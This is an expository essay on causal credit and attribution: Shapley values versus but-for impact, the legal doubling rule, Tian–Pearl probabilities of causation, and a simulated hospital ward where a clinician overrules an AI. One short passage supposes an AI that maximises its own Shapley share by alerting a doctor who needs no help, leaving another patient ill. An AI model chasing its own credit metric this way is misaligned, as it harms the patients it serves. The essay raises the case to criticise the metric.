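In both stories the rescuers are interchangeable, so the Shapley value, calculated from the rescue alone, gives the same shares as the Share-of-the-Total View and leads to the same wrong conclusion about what to do.

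Parfit doesn't defend the plain but-for test, however. When two people shoot a third and either shot alone would have been fatal, he holds that both shooters act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do harm. He reaches this conclusion without counting each shooter as causing half a death.

### The charity accounts that add up to too much

The same dispute arises in practice in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members often measure an action's impact as the value of the world with the action minus its value without it. Sempere argued in a 2019 forum post that they should use Shapley values instead.

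The main complaint is double counting. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R each cost $1,000 and produce 10 units. If both donors give to P, each can claim all 15 units, because P needs both donations. Their claims add up to 30, twice what they achieved. If they fund Q and R instead, each can claim only 10, although the world gets 20. A donor who wants the largest personal claim will therefore prefer P, even though it produces less good. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 for P and 10 for Q or R, so a donor who wants the largest Shapley share will prefer to fund Q and R.

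Claims can also add up to less than the total. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so by the but-for measure neither had any impact. The Shapley value gives them half each. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. He imagines ten people who each copy a language model and release it freely, where the first release alone does all the damage. By the but-for measure none of the ten makes a difference, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage.

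*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases where people cooperate. The EA Forum's reference page *Shapley values* presents the values more cautiously, as a possible correction to impact estimates when several groups work on the same thing.

One reply is that the double counting isn't an error. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* restates Parfit's argument with a debating contest in which two of three judges vote for the winner. In the but-for sense, the winner and each of those two judges are responsible for the whole victory, but there was only one victory. The figures mislead only if someone adds them up, which people sometimes do. A foundation that sums the lives saved in its grantees' annual reports will get too large a number if several grantees count the same lives.

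A second reply uses Alice and Bob's story to make the same point against the rule as the miners' case. Suppose Bob has already given $1,000 to P and can't get it back. If Alice completes P, the world gets 15 units. If she funds Q, Bob's money is wasted and the world gets 10. Her Shapley share of P is only 7.5, so a donor who simply compared that share with the 10 units from Q would choose the worse outcome.

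One defence is that Bob no longer has a decision to make, so he should be treated as part of the background. Alice is then the only contributor and gets credit for all 15 units, as she does under the but-for measure. This gives the right answer, but someone must decide which choices are still open before calculating anything. That can be hard to judge. Large donors deal with one another year after year, and one may hold money back this year because it expects another to fill the gap.

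Another defence is to include what people would otherwise have done in the value function, as Sempere already does. If one charity's $1 million for bed nets attracts $400,000 from a foundation that would have spent it half as well elsewhere, the charity's Shapley value is $1.1 million and the foundation's is $300,000. For the miners, each group's value can likewise include the ten people you could have saved. If you would have saved them whenever there were too few others to raise the lift, your Shapley value is 26 if you join the platform and 28 if you go elsewhere, so the right act now has the higher value.

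We fixed what every smaller group would have achieved, so your choice affects only the value of the full group. Your share includes that value once, with a weight of 1/n, which is 1/5 here, so saving ten more people in total raises your share by two. Your share goes up exactly when the total goes up, so choosing the act that saves the most people, as Parfit recommends, gives the same answer without the division.

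However, this repair gives up the advantage that Sempere wanted. If Alice and Bob each expect the other to give to P, each does best by giving to P as well, and they end up with 15 units when they could have had 20. To avoid this, they need to talk and choose a plan together, and then they can simply compare the totals.

### Past credit and the next decision

Sempere claims that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good, and offers an informal proof. The miners' case is a counterexample if the shares are calculated from the rescue alone. The argument for using Shapley values to divide past credit is much stronger. When the shares in a prize, a bill or an impact report must add up to a fixed total, we can't credit each rescuer with all hundred lives, and Shapley's axioms reasonably describe what fairness requires.

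The two uses can also diverge for AI advice. Suppose that an AI system can send only one alert today. The first doctor already favours the right drug for a serious illness, as in version 1 of the treatment example. The second doctor has not thought of the right drug for a milder illness, and curing it is worth a quarter as much as curing the serious one. Both patients will take whatever their doctors prescribe.

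The AI's Shapley share will be 1/6 of a recovery if it alerts the first doctor and 1/8 if it alerts the second, because it will then split credit for 1/4 of a recovery equally with the patient. An AI that maximised its share would alert the first doctor, who was going to prescribe the drug anyway, and the second patient would stay ill.

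## Illness claims and what group data say about one person

We can apply Shapley's rule only if we know what would have happened in the same case without some of the contributors. A court hearing an illness claim rarely knows this. The best evidence often comes from studies of other people, and the court has to judge from them whether the product this claimant used caused the disease. The same problem arises when we ask whether a patient recovered because of an AI's advice.

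### The doubling rule

In the 1990s, women across the United States sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that leaking silicone had given them autoimmune diseases. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, Judge Jones (1996) had to decide whether experts for some of these women could testify about the cause of the women's illnesses. Oregon law required the women to show that the implants were more likely than not a substantial factor. Jones held that the experts therefore needed studies with a relative risk greater than 2, meaning that the rate of disease among exposed people was more than twice the rate among unexposed people.

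The reasoning came from a reference manual for judges. At a relative risk of 2, the exposure accounts for as many cases among exposed people as all other causes combined, so there is a 50% chance that it caused an exposed person's disease.

The women's experts relied on 16 studies. Only one had found a statistical relationship between implants and disease, with a relative risk of 1.24. A newer study had reported a relative risk of 2.27, but it existed only as a conference abstract and included just three women with implants. Jones excluded the testimony.

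The doubling rule concerns the individual claimant. As in the Lipitor lawsuit, courts also ask whether the product can cause the disease at all. The Tenth Circuit (2005), a federal appeals court, refused to consider one woman's own illness until she had reliable evidence that it could. In another implant case, decided in 2004, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California required both kinds of proof from the family of Toni Cagle, a nurse who had died of breast cancer.

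Some lawyers don't accept the doubling rule. *Proof Of Causation*, a paper by the law firm Hunton, quotes a draft of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. The draft called such thresholds "usually inappropriate" for proving what caused an individual's disease.

### Three probabilities

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what group data can establish about a single case. Let A equal 1 if a patient's doctor received the AI's advice, and let R equal 1 if the patient recovered. Let R₁ record whether the patient would recover with the advice, and R₀ whether the patient would recover without it. Tian and Pearl use three probabilities, which Pearl had defined in 1999:

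- Probability of necessity: PN = P(R₀ = 0 | A = 1, R = 1). Given that an advised patient recovered, this is the probability that the patient would have stayed ill without the advice.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(R₁ = 1 | A = 0, R = 0). Given that an unadvised patient stayed ill, this is the probability that the patient would have recovered with the advice.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(R₁ = 1, R₀ = 0). This is the proportion of all patients who would recover with the advice and stay ill without it.

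The court's question is about PN, the probability that the exposure passes the but-for test, with exposure in place of advice and disease in place of recovery. PS matters more to someone who is still ill and wonders whether advice would help.

### One trial, two populations

Suppose a perfect randomised trial in which 300 of 1,000 advised patients recover and 200 of 1,000 unadvised patients do. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so we can treat both as samples of one population. That population can contain four types of patient, and very different mixtures of them produce the same trial result:

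| Patients per 1,000 | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover only with advice | 100 | 300 |
| Recover either way | 200 | 0 |
| Recover only without advice | 0 | 200 |
| Stay ill either way | 700 | 500 |
| Total recovering if advised | 300 | 300 |
| Total recovering if not advised | 200 | 200 |

In population 1, 100 of the 300 recovered patients in the advised group recovered because of the advice, so PN is 1/3. In population 2, all 300 did, so PN is 1. Every value in between is also possible. If c patients per 1,000 recover either way, PN is (300 − c)/300, and c can be anything from 0 to 200.

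A larger trial would not help, because it would only measure the two recovery rates more precisely, and we already know them exactly. We don't know how many patients would recover both with the advice and without it, and no trial of this kind can measure that number because each patient is in only one group.

With p₁ for the recovery rate among advised patients and p₀ for the rate among unadvised ones, Tian and Pearl's bounds for this situation are

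max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

The bounds are sharp, meaning no method could narrow them without further data or assumptions. Dividing by 1 − p₀ instead of p₁ gives the bounds for PS, which are 1/8 and 3/8 here. The undivided expressions give the bounds for PNS, which are 0.1 and 0.3.

One further assumption fixes PN exactly. If the advice never harms anyone, no patient recovers only without it. The 200 patients per 1,000 who recover without advice would then also recover with it, so only 100 of the 300 owe their recovery to the advice, and PN is 1/3. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. With RR for the relative risk p₁/p₀, which is 1.5 here, it gives

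PN = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

The judges' manual relies on this formula, which gives 1/2 for a relative risk of 2. So the manual's reasoning requires that the exposure never prevents the disease in anyone and that exposed and unexposed people are otherwise comparable.

### What a relative risk below 2 leaves open

If the exposure might prevent some cases, 1 − 1/RR is only the lowest possible value of PN. Without confounding, a relative risk above 2 still means that PN is above one half, so Tian and Pearl call the doubling rule conservative. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that PN is below one half. For example, the relative risk in the trial is 1.5, and PN could be as high as 1.

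For the implants, a relative risk of 1.24 means that PN is at least 19%. PN could exceed one half only if the implants also prevented a great deal of disease. Suppose 100 women in a large group would fall ill without implants and 124 with them. If the implants caused more than 62 of the 124 cases, fewer than 62 of those women would have fallen ill anyway, so the implants must have protected more than 38 of the 100 who would have fallen ill without them. A claimant would need strong evidence to make that believable, so Jones's threshold was more reasonable in this case than the mathematics alone suggests.

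Timing raises a more realistic difficulty, which the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins described in 1988. Suppose an exposure makes everyone who would have developed a disease at 70 develop it at 65. A study that counts cases up to the age of 75 will show a relative risk of 1, even though every patient lost five healthy years. Relative risk measures only excess cases, those that would not otherwise have occurred in the period studied. Greenland and Robins therefore distinguished these from the full set of cases to which the exposure contributed.

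Advice has the same problem when there is a backup. In version 2 of the treatment example, the advice is an actual cause of the recovery under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, but PN for this patient is 0 because the doctor would have prescribed the drug anyway. So even if advice never harms anyone, it could have helped produce all 300 recoveries in the trial, not just the 100 extra ones. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that PN and PS are too crude for cases with several stages, where the route from cause to effect matters.

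### Narrowing the range with patients' characteristics

Jones noted that a relative risk below 2 might be relevant under some circumstances, but the women's experts had not tried to distinguish them from the women in the studies. Such distinctions can matter a great deal. Suppose half of the patients in each group of the trial were under 50:

| Recoveries | Advised | Not advised |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 (500 patients in each group) | 250 | 50 |
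| 50 or over (500 patients in each group) | 50 | 150 |
| All patients | 300 | 200 |

At least 200 of the younger patients' 250 recoveries must be due to the advice, so PN for all recovered, advised patients is now at least 200/300, or 2/3. The split also refutes the assumption that advice never harms, because the advice must have prevented at least 100 recoveries among the older patients. The earlier answer of 1/3 was therefore wrong, although the overall figures didn't show this. Even a split that showed no harm wouldn't prove the no-harm assumption, since a different split might still reveal harm.

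PN is at least 80% for a younger patient but could be anywhere from 0 to 100% for an older one. A claim about "this patient" is therefore always a claim about patients who share certain recorded characteristics, and each side in a dispute has a reason to choose characteristics that favour it.

Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give a more extreme example. The outcome is less common with the treatment than without it, with a relative risk of 5/9, yet splitting the data into two subgroups shows that PN is at least 60%. They prove that bounds calculated from the characteristics that define subgroups, called covariates, are sharp. A subgroup adds to the lower bound only if the treatment raised the outcome's rate in it, and it adds steadily more as the effect grows. The bound therefore has a kink where a subgroup's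 effect is zero, and ordinary margins of error can be wrong there. Their method gives valid margins if few patients belong to subgroups with effects near zero.

Covariates can also lower the upper bound. In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, Shu, Lei and Li (2027) describe a hypothetical study of 900 people and a drug meant to prevent diabetes. They ask what share of people would stay healthy if they took the drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it. Each part of this pattern holds for more than half of the people, and under the basic bounds, up to 55.1% could fit the whole pattern. Splitting the group by family history lowers that maximum to 3.3%.

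### When the advised chose to ask

Suppose that in everyday practice doctors treat 2,000 patients like those in the trial and consult the AI about the 1,000 who seem hardest to treat. Of these, 200 recover, compared with 300 of the other 1,000. Because of this confounding, these figures alone are consistent with any PN from 0 to 1.

Combining them with the trial is much more informative. The trial shows that 20% of such patients recover without advice, which would be 400 of the 2,000. The patients whose doctors didn't ask account for 300 of those, so only 100 of the patients whose doctors did ask would have recovered without advice. 200 of them recovered, so at least 100 recovered because of the advice. PN is therefore at least 1/2 for the patients who recovered after their doctors asked, and exactly 1/2 if the advice never harms.

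Tian and Pearl's bounds for combined data generalise this reasoning:

- Lower bound: the larger of 0 and [P(R = 1) − P(R₀ = 1)] / P(A = 1, R = 1)
- Upper bound: the smaller of 1 and [P(R₀ = 0) − P(A = 0, R = 0)] / P(A = 1, R = 1)

The trial supplies the probabilities that contain R₀, and everyday practice supplies the others.

Their example is a lawsuit over a painkiller. In an invented trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 in the comparison group. The formula 1 − 1/RR gives 12.5%, which favours the manufacturer. Among 2,000 people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died. According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-users already account for all 28, so neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and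 PN is 100%.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers. If 27 non-users had died instead of 28, the lower bound would fall from 100% to 50%. If 29 had died, the trial and everyday figures would be inconsistent, which would show that they came from different kinds of patients. Small errors have large effects because the formula divides by the proportion of people who both took the drug and died. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to calculate how many trial patients and everyday patients a study needs to estimate such bounds with a chosen precision.

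An AI can usually choose among more than two recommendations. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) gives formulas for any finite number of treatments and outcomes. One of its invented examples combines data from 900 trial patients and 900 patients who chose among three treatments. The formulas show that at least 50.9% of patients would do well on the first treatment, badly on the second and moderately on the third. An earlier method gave a lower bound of only 42.8%, which was too low to show that these patients were a majority. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) later proved that such formulas give the narrowest possible bounds for any number of treatments and outcomes.

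### Using records of what the doctor did

Advice affects recovery through the doctor's decision, an intermediate step that statisticians call a mediator. Records of that decision can narrow the range further. Suppose the trial also recorded that doctors prescribed the drug to 500 of the 1,000 advised patients and 250 of the 1,000 unadvised ones. In both groups, half of the patients with a prescription recovered, and so did a tenth of those without one. The totals are the same as before, with 300 recoveries among advised patients and 200 among unadvised ones.

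We need three assumptions:

- The advice affects recovery only through the prescription.
- Nothing unrecorded influences both the prescription and the recovery.
- The advice never talks a doctor out of prescribing.

The advice then changed the prescription for exactly 250 of the 1,000 advised patients. Half of those 250 recovered, so at most 125 recoveries are due to the advice. The difference between the groups shows that at least 100 are. PN therefore lies between 1/3 and 5/12. This range is much narrower than 1/3 to 1, and we get it without assuming that the drug never harms anyone.

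Most of the gain depends on the third assumption. If the advice might have dissuaded some doctors from prescribing, it might also have persuaded more than 250 others to prescribe, and the upper bound rises to 11/12. The second assumption is also doubtful, since doctors often prescribe according to how ill a patient looks.

Earlier methods typically needed a complete causal diagram, showing every relevant variable and how it affects the others. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, treat each known fact as a constraint and have a computer search for the lowest and highest probabilities that satisfy them all. Their method can combine covariates with mediators. It can also use one dataset that records age and another that records previous illness, even if no dataset records both.

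### Outcomes that come in degrees

The no-harm assumption is less powerful when an outcome is more than a yes or no. Chaoge and colleagues define PN for continuous outcomes by using two thresholds. Suppose 30% of advised savers end up with at least $120,000, while 10% of unadvised savers end up with at least $120,000 and 20% with at least $100,000. PN is then the probability that an advised saver who has at least $120,000 would have had less than $100,000 without the advice.

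Of every 1,000 advised savers, 300 reach $120,000. At most 200 of them would have reached $100,000 without advice, so the probability that one of the 300 would have fallen short of $100,000 without it is at least 1/3. If advice never harms, the 300 include the 100 who would have reached $120,000 without it, so the probability is at most 2/3. The no-harm assumption gave an exact PN in the trial, but here it leaves a wide range because we don't know how much each person gained.

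Chaoge and colleagues suggest assuming instead that savers who do well with advice also tend to do well without it. The probability is then at most 80%. This assumption is easier to believe than the claim that advice never harms anyone, but it cannot be confirmed from data that show each saver's result only with advice or only without it.

### If recovery is partly a matter of chance

The table of four patient types assumes that what would happen to each patient without advice is fixed. But some processes may involve real chance, so that even a complete description of the patient leaves the outcome open. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that this possibility alone doesn't change Tian and Pearl's bounds. It does change which further assumptions are plausible.

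Suppose nothing hidden distinguishes the patients in the trial, and each has a 30% chance of recovery with advice and a 20% chance without it. On Watson and Beckers's account, imagining a recovered patient without the advice means drawing the outcome again with a 20% chance of recovery. The patient then has a 4/5 chance of staying ill, so PN is 4/5. The no-harm assumption gave 1/3 for the same trial.

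The two answers rest on different pictures of the patients. On the no-harm picture, 200 of the 300 patients who recovered would have recovered with or without the advice. On the chance picture, no patient was certain to recover, so each recovery was partly luck, and the luck might have been different without the advice. But the chance picture also implies that 14% of all patients would stay ill with the advice and recover without it, even though the advice raised everyone's chances. Some people will find it odd to say that the advice harmed those patients.

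An intermediate view is that hidden differences between patients matter, but everyone has at least a 5% chance of recovering and at least a 5% chance of staying ill, with or without advice. Watson and Beckers call this kind of assumption a margin condition. For the trial, it puts PN between 47.5% and 92.5%, which excludes the no-harm answer of 1/3. For advice that people choose to seek, they also offer a way to allow some confounding while limiting how far hidden factors can affect who seeks it. Before accepting 1/3, 4/5 or any other single figure, a court would therefore have to decide how much of recovery is chance, which it can't learn from the trial.

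### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists also calculate how much of a disease is due to each of its causes. The attributable fraction for a cause is the proportion of cases that would disappear if that cause were absent. The fractions for different causes need not add up to 100%, though people often expect them to.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained why in 1976. In his model, a disease occurs when every condition in a set is present, and each condition is a component cause. Phenylketonuria, a disorder that can damage the brain, requires both a genetic defect and a diet containing the amino acid phenylalanine. Removing either prevents the damage, so 100% of it is attributable to the gene and 100% to the diet. A disease with five necessary components would have attributable fractions totalling 500%. The model is close to the NESS test. In the treatment example,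 the two complete sets are the advice with the pills and the doctor's judgement with the pills.

The same thing happens with advice. Suppose a nurse had phoned every patient in the trial once a week, and that a larger trial also tested what happens without the calls:

| Recoveries per 1,000 patients | No calls | Weekly calls |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 30 | 200 |
| Advice | 60 | 300 |

Without the advice, recoveries fall from 300 to 200, so the advice's attributable fraction is 33%. Without the calls, recoveries fall to 60, so the calls' attributable fraction is 80%. The two fractions add up to 113%, even though 10% of the recoveries would have happened without either.

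To see where the excess comes from, assume that neither factor harms anyone and that no patient needed one of the two but would have recovered with either. Then of the 300 recovered patients, 30 needed neither, 30 needed only the advice, 170 needed only the calls and 70 needed both. Each attributable fraction correctly includes all 70, so adding the fractions counts them twice.

Averaging over the two orders in which the causes can be added removes the double counting. If the advice comes first, it adds 30 recoveries and the calls add 240. If the calls come first, they add 170 and the advice adds 100. The averages are 65 for the advice and 205 for the calls, or about 22% and 68%. With the 10% who needed neither, the total is 100%. Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed average attributable fractions of this kind in 1995, and the calculation is the same as Shapley's.

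The averaging gives the advice full credit for the 30 patients who needed only the advice, and half the credit for the 70 who needed both the advice and the calls. The full credit is based on what those 30 patients needed. The equal split for the other 70 is a stipulation, though it may be a fair way to divide a payment. Each of them would have stayed ill if either the advice or the calls had been missing, so no further experiment could show that the advice contributed half of the recovery rather than a third.

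The averaged shares have a practical advantage, because group data can determine them even when the data don't show how many patients needed which factors. In the larger trial, the number of patients who would have recovered with either factor alone could be anything from 0 to 30. The averages are 65 and 205 whatever that number is, because they depend only on the four totals in the table.

The court needs the probability that a recovered patient in this trial would have stayed ill without the advice. If advice never harms, that probability is still 1/3, not 22%. The 22% also does not measure what a clinic would lose by switching the AI off. If the nurse kept phoning, the clinic would lose 100 recoveries per 1,000 patients, not 65.

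## A simulated hospital ward where a clinician can overrule an AI

Group data usually leave a range of answers about a single case, because nobody can replay a patient's year without the AI's advice. Researchers can replay a case if it is simulated. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, used a simulated hospital ward to work out how one different decision would have changed a patient's chances, and how much of that change would have come about through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI.

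### Twenty rounds of treatment

Each simulated patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and one patient in five also has diabetes, which affects how glucose fluctuates. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, which are the possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, including none. The clinician reviews the recommendation and may override it with another treatment. Success means the patient survives for 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

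The clinician is also a computer program. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) trained the clinician on the simulator's true probabilities and the AI on slightly wrong ones that overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors. The AI therefore recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would. When each acts alone, similar numbers of patients die, but the clinician's patients tend to go home sooner.

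A trust parameter between 0 and 1 sets how readily the clinician accepts the AI's recommendations. At 1, the clinician never overrules the AI. The parameter doesn't change with the patient's condition, though a real clinician would presumably overrule the AI more often when a recommendation looked dangerous.

The AI on this ward also has more power than the one in the treatment example, whose advice has no effect until the doctor prescribes the drug. The ward AI's recommendation takes effect unless the clinician overrides it.

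### A different choice at step 10

In the case that Triantafyllou and colleagues work through, the AI recommended antibiotics and ventilation at step 10. The clinician let this stand, and the treatment eventually failed. To find out what would have happened if the clinician had given antibiotics and vasopressors instead, they used a standard method with three steps:

1. Infer which values of the simulator's hidden random numbers could have produced the actual run, and draw one set of them.
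2. Replay the run with those numbers and the new treatment at step 10, letting the patient, the AI and the clinician respond as they would have done.
3. Repeat this with many draws and average the results.

Reusing the random numbers gives the patient in the replay the same luck as the actual patient, so this is a question about the same patient.

The override would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. Triantafyllou and colleagues call the change in the expected outcome the total counterfactual effect. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the effect here is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82.

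The 2023 study counted a patient as "saved" if they would have lived past the moment when they actually died, even if they would have died soon after. The later study closely follows the same set-up, so the 82% is best read the same way.

A total effect doesn't show how a different action would have helped. Suppose a different recommendation from the AI would probably have saved a patient. It might have been a better treatment, or it might have been so odd that the clinician would have taken over. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that the total effect would be large in both cases, although the alternative recommendation would have been a good one only in the first.

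### Later decisions and the patient's condition

The override at step 10 could have helped directly, by changing the patient's condition, and indirectly, through the different decisions the clinician and the AI would then have made in later rounds. To separate these effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues first replay the case with the override and record every later decision. They then replay it as a hybrid run, keeping the original treatment at step 10 but forcing the clinician and the AI to make the recorded decisions afterwards.

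| Run | Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Antibiotics and ventilation | As they happened | 0 |
| Hybrid | Antibiotics and ventilation | As they would have been after the override | 0.374 |
| Override | Antibiotics and vasopressors | As they would have been after the override | 0.82 |

In the hybrid run, the clinician and the AI treat the patient as if vasopressors had been given at step 10, although they were not. This is as strange as Billy's accurate throw missing the bottle, but it isolates the effect of the later decisions, because nothing else differs from the actual case. The survival probability rises from 0 to 0.374. This increase is the total agent-specific effect, and it is 45.6% of the 0.82.

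The rest is the difference between the hybrid run and the override run. Triantafyllou and colleagues measure it backwards. They start from the override run, keep its later decisions and take away the new treatment's direct influence on the patient. Survival falls from 0.82 to 0.374, so this "reverse state-specific effect" is −0.446. Their formula subtracts it:

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect
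0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446)

The part that runs through the patient's condition is therefore 0.446, or 54.4% of the total. It measures how the different treatment would have affected the patient's body, given the later decisions. Unlike the corresponding part for the year of pills in the treatment example, it isn't the patient's share of the credit.

If this part were measured forwards, by changing the treatment at step 10 and keeping all later decisions as they actually were, the two parts would not always add up to the total effect. Suppose a patient survives only if the clinician gives vasopressors at step 10 and the later decisions also change to suit that treatment. Either change alone achieves nothing, so the two forward effects are both 0, while the total effect is 1. If either change alone were enough, the forward effects would add up to 2.

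Measuring one part in reverse makes the parts add up to the total effect, but it also determines which part gets credit for any effect that needs both changes. The formula assigns all of it to the patient's condition. We could just as well start with the patient's condition and measure the later decisions in reverse. The parts would still add up, but the later decisions would get all the credit for that effect. Picking one of these versions is like picking one order of joining in Shapley's rule, which would average the two orders and give each part half. The formula follows the structure of one that Pearl published in 2001 for splitting direct from indirect effects, but that doesn't make 45.6% and 54.4% the only defensible split.

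### Dividing each part further

For the later decisions, Triantafyllou and colleagues do use Shapley's rule. The value of a group is the effect that runs through its members alone. To find the AI's value, for example, they set its later decisions to those it would have made after the override and hold the clinician's at their actual values. They then average over the two orders in which the clinician and the AI can join the group, as for the two cars on the snowy road. In the worked case, this gives the clinician's later decisions about 19.1% of the total effect and the AI's 26.5%.

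To illustrate how such shares arise, suppose that the clinician's new decisions alone would have saved the patient with probability 0.06 and the AI's alone with probability 0.12, both invented figures. Together they save the patient with probability 0.374, which is 0.194 more than the sum. Shapley's rule splits that surplus equally, so the clinician gets 0.06 + 0.097 = 0.157 and the AI gets 0.12 + 0.097 = 0.217. Dividing these by 0.82 gives the shares of 19.1% and 26.5%.

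The part that runs through the patient's condition needs a different method because patient states follow one another in time, unlike agents, who could join in any order. Triantafyllou and colleagues use variance to measure how uncertain chance makes the difference in outcome between the hybrid run and the override run. They imagine learning the hidden random numbers one step at a time, and give each step a share in proportion to how much it reduces that variance.

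For instance, if the variance starts at 0.25 and learning the random outcome at step 11 reduces it to 0.20 on average, step 11 gets a fifth of the effect. If step 13 then removes the remaining variance, it gets the other four fifths. In the worked case, step 13 gets nearly all of the effect. Anyone who knew what the patient's condition would have been at step 13 could predict this part of the effect almost perfectly.

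This shows where the outcome of the override would have become clear, which could help a hospital decide which moments of a case to examine. It is less convincing as a division of causal credit. A step at which the patient was certain to improve gets no share, however much the improvement mattered, because an event that is certain has no variance. The numbers for each step also include the randomness in the clinician's and the AI's decisions at that step, so the division is not purely among changes in the patient's body.

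### 600 failed runs

For the larger experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 runs at various levels of trust in which treatment failed. They tried every alternative action that the AI or the clinician could have taken, and kept the 8,728 alternatives with a total effect of at least 0.8.

That is an average of more than 14 alternative actions per failed run, each of which would probably have prevented the same death. Their effects can't be shares of one outcome, since they add up to many times the total. The method divides the effect of one changed action, which the user has to choose. The 45.6% and 54.4% are the shares for the override at step 10, and an alternative at step 7 would have its own total effect and division.

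As expected, the separate effects of the clinician's and the AI's later decisions did not add up to their joint effect. The discrepancy was as large as 95%. The Shapley shares always added up, as the efficiency axiom guarantees.

As the clinician's trust in the AI rose, the AI's average share rose and the clinician's fell. When the clinician never overrode the AI, the clinician's share was zero. This is reassuring, since a clinician who never intervenes cannot respond to a changed treatment. In the 2023 study, Triantafyllou and colleagues compared their measure with an older "path-specific" one, which let the changed treatment go on acting on the patient while measuring the clinician's response. The older measure failed the same check, because it could give a positive effect to a clinician who blindly followed the AI.

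The clinician's reactions mattered even at fairly high trust. With the trust parameter at 0.6, nearly 40% of the alternative AI actions with a total effect above 0.8 had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician. Someone who judged these recommendations by their total effects alone would often also be measuring the clinician's rescue work.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the division among patient states on 437 actions taken between 4 and 10 rounds before the end of a run. For most of them, only a few states had a significant share, as in the worked case.

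### A planner that can only give instructions

The same paper includes an experiment closer to pure advice, in which a language model plans for two simulated workers. The workers carry coloured objects across a grid to matching destinations. Some squares have random penalties, which are smaller for a worker carrying an object of the matching colour. In the actual run, both workers follow the planner's instructions and deliver pink objects.

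Triantafyllou and colleagues began by making the second worker disobey and pick up a green object. The planner responded by sending that worker to the green destination. The first worker carried on as before and got a Shapley share of zero. The planner also got zero, even though it had changed its instructions. The second worker got the whole agent-specific effect.

The planner gets zero credit because of how the method defines a group's effect. The method either sets the second worker's later moves to those the worker would have made after receiving the new instruction, or holds them at their actual values. In both cases, adding the instruction changes nothing. The planner is therefore a non-contributor in Shapley's sense, even though the worker went to the green destination because of the planner's instruction.

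A second experiment changed the planner's own instruction so that it told the worker to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same as before, but this time all of it ran through the second worker's response. None ran directly through the environment, because the planner can't move anything.

These scores are better understood as describing the route an effect takes than as assigning credit. If they were credit, an adviser who acts only through other people would never earn any for its later advice. In the treatment example with a doctor who has no opinion (G = 0), silencing the AI would prevent the recovery because the doctor would not prescribe the treatment. The whole effect would run through the doctor's response, so a score of 100% for that response would be correct, but the AI's recommendation would still pass the but-for test.

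### What the simulator cannot know

The replays require the probability of every change in the patient's condition and of every decision by the clinician and the AI. The researchers knew all of these for the simulated ward because they had adapted an existing simulator that supplied the probabilities for the patient, and had trained the clinician and the AI themselves. A hospital would have to estimate these probabilities from records.

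Even knowing all the probabilities isn't enough to determine what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment, just as the exact recovery rates in the trial did not settle any single patient's case. Suppose that ventilation leaves half of a group of patients with low blood pressure and half with high glucose, while vasopressors leave half with low blood pressure and half stable. If one patient received ventilation and ended up with low blood pressure, we can't tell from these probabilities whether vasopressors would have left that patient stable.

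To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity. We rank the possible values of each variable and assume that a higher hidden number never produces a lower-ranked value. If f is the equation that fixes the variable, c stands for its causes and u for the hidden number, the assumption is

if u₁ < u₂, then f(c, u₁) ≤ f(c, u₂)

for every c. With only two possible outcomes, it rules out a treatment that helps some patients and harms others, much like the no-harm assumption for the recovery trial. With three or more, the answer can depend on the ranking.

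The hidden number is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If we rank the outcomes, from lowest to highest, as low blood pressure, high glucose and stable, both treatments give low blood pressure to everyone whose number is below 0.5. That includes our patient, so vasopressors would not have helped. If we instead rank them as stable, low blood pressure and high glucose, vasopressors make everyone with a number below 0.5 stable, while ventilation still gives those people low blood pressure. Both rankings fit the probabilities exactly, but the chance that vasopressors would have made our patient stable is 0% under the first and 100% under the second.

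The simulated patient's condition combines several vital signs, and there is no obvious way to rank all the combinations. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore repeated the ward experiment with five other randomly chosen rankings and found similar average shares. They also repeated the original calculations with ten different sets of random draws, which changed the estimates very little.

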